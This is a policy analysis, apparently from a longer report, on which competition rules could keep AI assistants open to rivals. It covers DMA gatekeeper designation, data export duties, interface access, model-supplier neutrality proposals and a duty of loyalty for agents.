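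## Which rules would keep AI assistants open to competition?

The EU could already impose many of the proposed duties on a dominant assistant, but it has never used the part of its law that covers assistants. In the United States and Britain, most of the rules are still proposals. A duty to let users take their data with them is the best candidate for adoption now, because it costs little and would be useful even if no assistant became dominant. Rules on how assistants choose plugins are harder to write, and nobody has yet shown that assistants choose unfairly.

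| Obstacle | Rule | Who must obey | What they must do | How to detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that work in only one assistant | Open interfaces and shared protocols | The maker of a dominant assistant | Offer plugin developers the functions its own products use | Ask outside engineers to build a working plugin from the published documents |
| Switching costs | Export of memory, chats and settings | Every assistant's maker, or only the largest | Supply a complete file that a rival can read | Export a test account and count what is missing |
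| Control over which plugin gets the customer | Fair ranking, or loyalty to the user | The maker of a dominant assistant or agent | Ignore ownership and commissions when choosing | Send thousands of similar requests and compare the choices |
| Dependence on a model supplier | Equal treatment of customers | Companies that sell access to models | Give similar customers the same price, speed and versions | Compare response times and inspect the supplier's records |

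None of these rules gets an assistant onto a phone or into a messaging service. The EU's Android and WhatsApp orders are meant to do that.

### How the Digital Markets Act could reach an assistant

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates for particular services, such as Google for its search engine. The law lists ten kinds of service, including virtual assistants. Legislators were thinking of voice assistants such as Siri, but their definition covers any software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and uses them to provide access to other services, as ChatGPT does when it books a table.

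A company normally qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

The number of business users is a bigger problem. For a virtual assistant, the law counts developers who make their own software available through it. ChatGPT had only 220 apps in February 2026, and a hotel would probably not count just because an agent visits its website. An assistant could therefore steer customers among a million businesses and still have fewer than the required 10,000 business users.

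The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, but this takes longer. On December 8, 2026, it did so for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The companies have six months to comply, so the duties will take effect almost 19 months after the investigations began in November 2025.

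The Commission has not yet designated any assistant under the DMA, as Constantin noted in September, although European broadcasters had asked it in March to designate Siri and others. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, found the DMA fit for purpose and recommended no amendments. The Commission promised, however, to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants.

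On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with dangers such as illegal content. OpenAI must now assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function and pay for independent audits, but the act does not require it to treat plugins fairly or help users leave.

### What a designation would change

A phone company can shut out rival agents, and a dominant agent can shut out the businesses that reach customers through it. The DMA is fairly well equipped to deal with phone companies, because the Commission has already designated Android and Apple's iOS. To deal with a dominant agent, the Commission would have to designate the agent itself.

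If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, OpenAI could not rank its own services above similar ones from other companies. It would have to let users transfer their data free of charge and in real time, and give other companies' services the same access to ChatGPT's features that its own services get. If OpenAI's document editor opened automatically whenever someone asked for a report, Notion could ask for the same ability.

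The DMA would still have gaps. Google has to share data about what people search for and click on, but that duty applies only to search engines, even though usage records may be one of a leading assistant's most lasting advantages. AI models are also not on the DMA's list of covered services, so although the law could make OpenAI treat Notion fairly inside ChatGPT, it could not make Anthropic sell Claude to Windsurf.

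The Commission can also act before a company's position is entrenched, if it expects that to happen soon. It can then impose only some of the duties, including data export and equal access to features but not fair ranking.

### Is it too early for rules?

ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that legislators designed the DMA for large, established companies that run a marketplace or an app store and sell their own products there. Most of the new AI companies grew without that advantage, and nobody knows what form assistants will take. Officials who regulate them now might discourage a better design or mistake a temporary lead for lasting power.

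This is a good reason not to write detailed new rules for assistants today, but a weaker reason not to use the existing category. OpenAI increasingly resembles the kind of company the DMA was meant for, because its new document and spreadsheet apps compete with plugins inside ChatGPT. ICLE also accepts that the DMA's premise, that antitrust cases often come too late, may apply to AI.

The DMA's size thresholds reduce the risk of acting early, because a startup with two million European users falls below them and can experiment freely. But they don't remove the risk, because much of the experimenting happens at the largest companies.

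The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the review, reports that many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the current rules strictly, and a large number wanted it to extend them to AI. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers, urged caution.

### Taking data to a rival

Some of those respondents wanted the law to require gatekeepers to transfer users' chatbot histories. European data protection law already entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given a company, whatever the company's size. But regulators have said this right doesn't extend to what the company infers. It covers a user's own messages, but probably not an assistant's conclusion that the user dislikes large hotels.

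The DMA's export duty is broader. It covers data that a person generates by using the service, and it gives continuous access. A new agent could therefore receive updates while the old one was still running, which would help a household that wanted to try both for a month. According to the European Commission, more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have built the DMA's data transfers into their services. This shows that businesses find the right useful, but it doesn't show how many people have switched because of it.

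An inspector could test an assistant's export by telling the assistant 100 facts, using it for a month and then moving the account to a rival. If the rival could read only 80 of the facts, the export would be incomplete. This test would not reveal whether the export left out records the inspector didn't know about, such as the assistant's notes on hotels it had rejected, so someone would also need to examine the company's systems.

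The main objection is that easy export makes data easier to steal. A criminal who tricked someone into approving a transfer could get years of private conversations at once. Facebook had a related problem when it let outside apps collect data about users' friends. One app's developer passed the data of up to 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

A second confirmation and a 24-hour wait would prevent some thefts and hardly bother a person who changes assistants once a year. The rule should specify these safeguards, because a company that designs its own could use security as an excuse to make leaving tedious.

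### Why publishing an interface may not be enough

In 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, asked for comments on a proposed investigation into Microsoft's business software. In its reply, Anonymous Provider of AI Services (2026) complained that Microsoft's Copilot has better access than other assistants to a firm's emails, meetings and documents. Microsoft offers some of this information through MCP, but only to customers with a Copilot license. A firm that wants another assistant to have the same information may therefore have to buy Copilot too.

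The complaint comes from a company that wants this access for its own products, but it illustrates how a service's owner can limit what rivals get through MCP.

The same company wants the CMA to make Microsoft build its own AI products using only public interfaces. Copilot would then suffer if those interfaces were slow or badly documented, so Microsoft would have a reason to fix them. An inspector could look for breaches by checking whether Copilot used any function that outsiders couldn't. New features might take longer, though, since Microsoft could not release one in Copilot before its public interface was ready.

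The CMA has so far been cautious about assistants. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, the British equivalent of gatekeeper status, but left out the Gemini assistant and said it would keep that decision under review.

A duty to disclose can take years to work. The 2002 decree gave companies a legal right to documentation of Microsoft's server protocols, but in 2006, more than three years after the decree took effect, the documentation was still so poor that Microsoft began rewriting it. That year, the European Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million for failing to make similar disclosures required by a separate order.

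A regulator can miss even an obvious breach. Microsoft had promised the European Commission that it would offer Windows users a choice of browsers, but from May 2011 to July 2012 a version of Windows left out the choice screen, and about 15 million people never saw it. The Commission, which had relied heavily on Microsoft's own reports, fined the company €561 million in 2013. A small change in how ChatGPT ranks hotels could go unnoticed for just as long, so a ranking rule would need automated tests and engineers to run them.

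### Equal treatment by model suppliers

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a neutrality law for companies that sell access to AI models, based partly on old US telephone law. A supplier could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. It could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not disguise discrimination. The rule would also cover the supplier's own applications, so Anthropic could not give Claude Code better terms than Cursor without a good reason.

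The draft also forbids suppliers from charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once. A supplier could not use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with that customer, or favor companies it has invested in when allocating scarce computing power.

Suppliers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and setting priorities. This would expose openly worse terms but not a quiet slowdown, which testing could detect. Suppose Cursor's requests take 2.4 seconds on average and another customer's take 2.0, with individual times typically varying by about a second. If each sent 400 test requests, chance would typically shift the difference between their averages by only about 0.07 seconds, so the 0.4-second gap would be unmistakable. Comparing Cursor with Claude Code is harder, because only Anthropic can see how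 it handles its own product's requests. The draft does not settle which agency would enforce the law.

Ramzanali and Rajan's rule might not have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, although they say it would have. The rule protects only "similarly situated" customers, and Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was in a different situation from its other customers.

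The draft has exceptions for fraud, security incidents and foreign adversaries, but it doesn't clearly allow a developer to limit a model's early release as a precaution. Suppose a new model is very good at breaking into computers, and its developer first gives it to a few security firms so that they can prepare defenses. Other customers could call this discrimination. A law should explicitly allow this kind of early access, with some outside check that the developer isn't just favoring its business partners.

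An earlier US bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have banned large platforms from favoring their own products. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models, but only after two federal agencies jointly designated the service. The full Senate never voted on the bill. Senators reintroduced another bill, the Open App Markets Act, in 2025, but it is about app stores.

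### Whom should an agent serve?

Fair ranking mainly protects the companies that write plugins. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, puts the user first. It proposes that an AI agent doing the work of a human agent, such as a real estate agent, should have the same legal duty to serve its client. It also calls for audits, interoperability, limits on surveillance, and measures to stop dominant companies from using their infrastructure or distribution to shut out rivals.

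Suppose ChatGPT can book a $200 hotel room that earns OpenAI a $20 commission, or a similar room elsewhere for $190 that earns it nothing. OpenAI owns neither hotel, so a ban on favoring its own products would not apply. A duty of loyalty would require ChatGPT to recommend the cheaper room, or at least require OpenAI to disclose the commission. The DMA's ranking rule might also help, because it requires fair conditions for everyone, but it would protect the second hotel more directly than the traveler.

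Disloyalty would be hard to prove from one booking, since the cheapest room isn't always the best. An auditor with access to the commission records could check thousands of bookings to see whether the agent favored rooms that paid the company more. A duty of loyalty would reduce what a dominant company could earn by exploiting its users, though it would not bring users to a rival assistant.

### Who can afford to comply?

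A rule meant to restrain large companies can help them instead. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of it, while a startup with $20 million spends 25%. The European Commission says the Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids this problem because it imposes compliance costs only on gatekeepers.

The neutrality draft has no size threshold and defines a foundation model so broadly that an ordinary spam filter might qualify. A startup that sold access to a small medical model would have to publish all its prices and defend every special discount, although few customers would suffer if it treated them badly. Limiting the law to suppliers with a substantial share of the market would fix most of these problems.

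A duty to let users export their data should apply to small companies too, because users can also get stuck with a small assistant. A small company could meet it by providing a simple file in a common format, and only the largest would have to offer continuous transfers.

### Which problems have already appeared?

The best-documented problem is that platform owners restrict rival assistants. Google kept Android functions largely for Gemini, and Meta banned other general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp, so the European orders address restrictions that companies have already imposed.

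Model suppliers have also refused customers, but the evidence so far supports a narrower rule than full neutrality. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting its access to models. A 90-day notice requirement would have prevented much of the disruption without forcing Anthropic to supply a competitor forever. The rule would still need an exception for dangerous models.

Gaps in data export are a minor problem for most people today. A rule requiring export is still worth having because it would cost little, and because personal agents will accumulate records that are harder to replace than a chat history.

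Rules on fair ranking, loyalty and exclusive plugin functions mostly address predicted problems. OpenAI has the means and the motive to favor its own products, but there is no good public evidence that it does so in ways that harm users. Independent testing of ChatGPT's choices should therefore come before detailed rules about them. The audits that OpenAI must now pay for under the Digital Services Act could be a start, but they cover only ChatGPT's search function and were not designed to check whether it treats competitors fairly.
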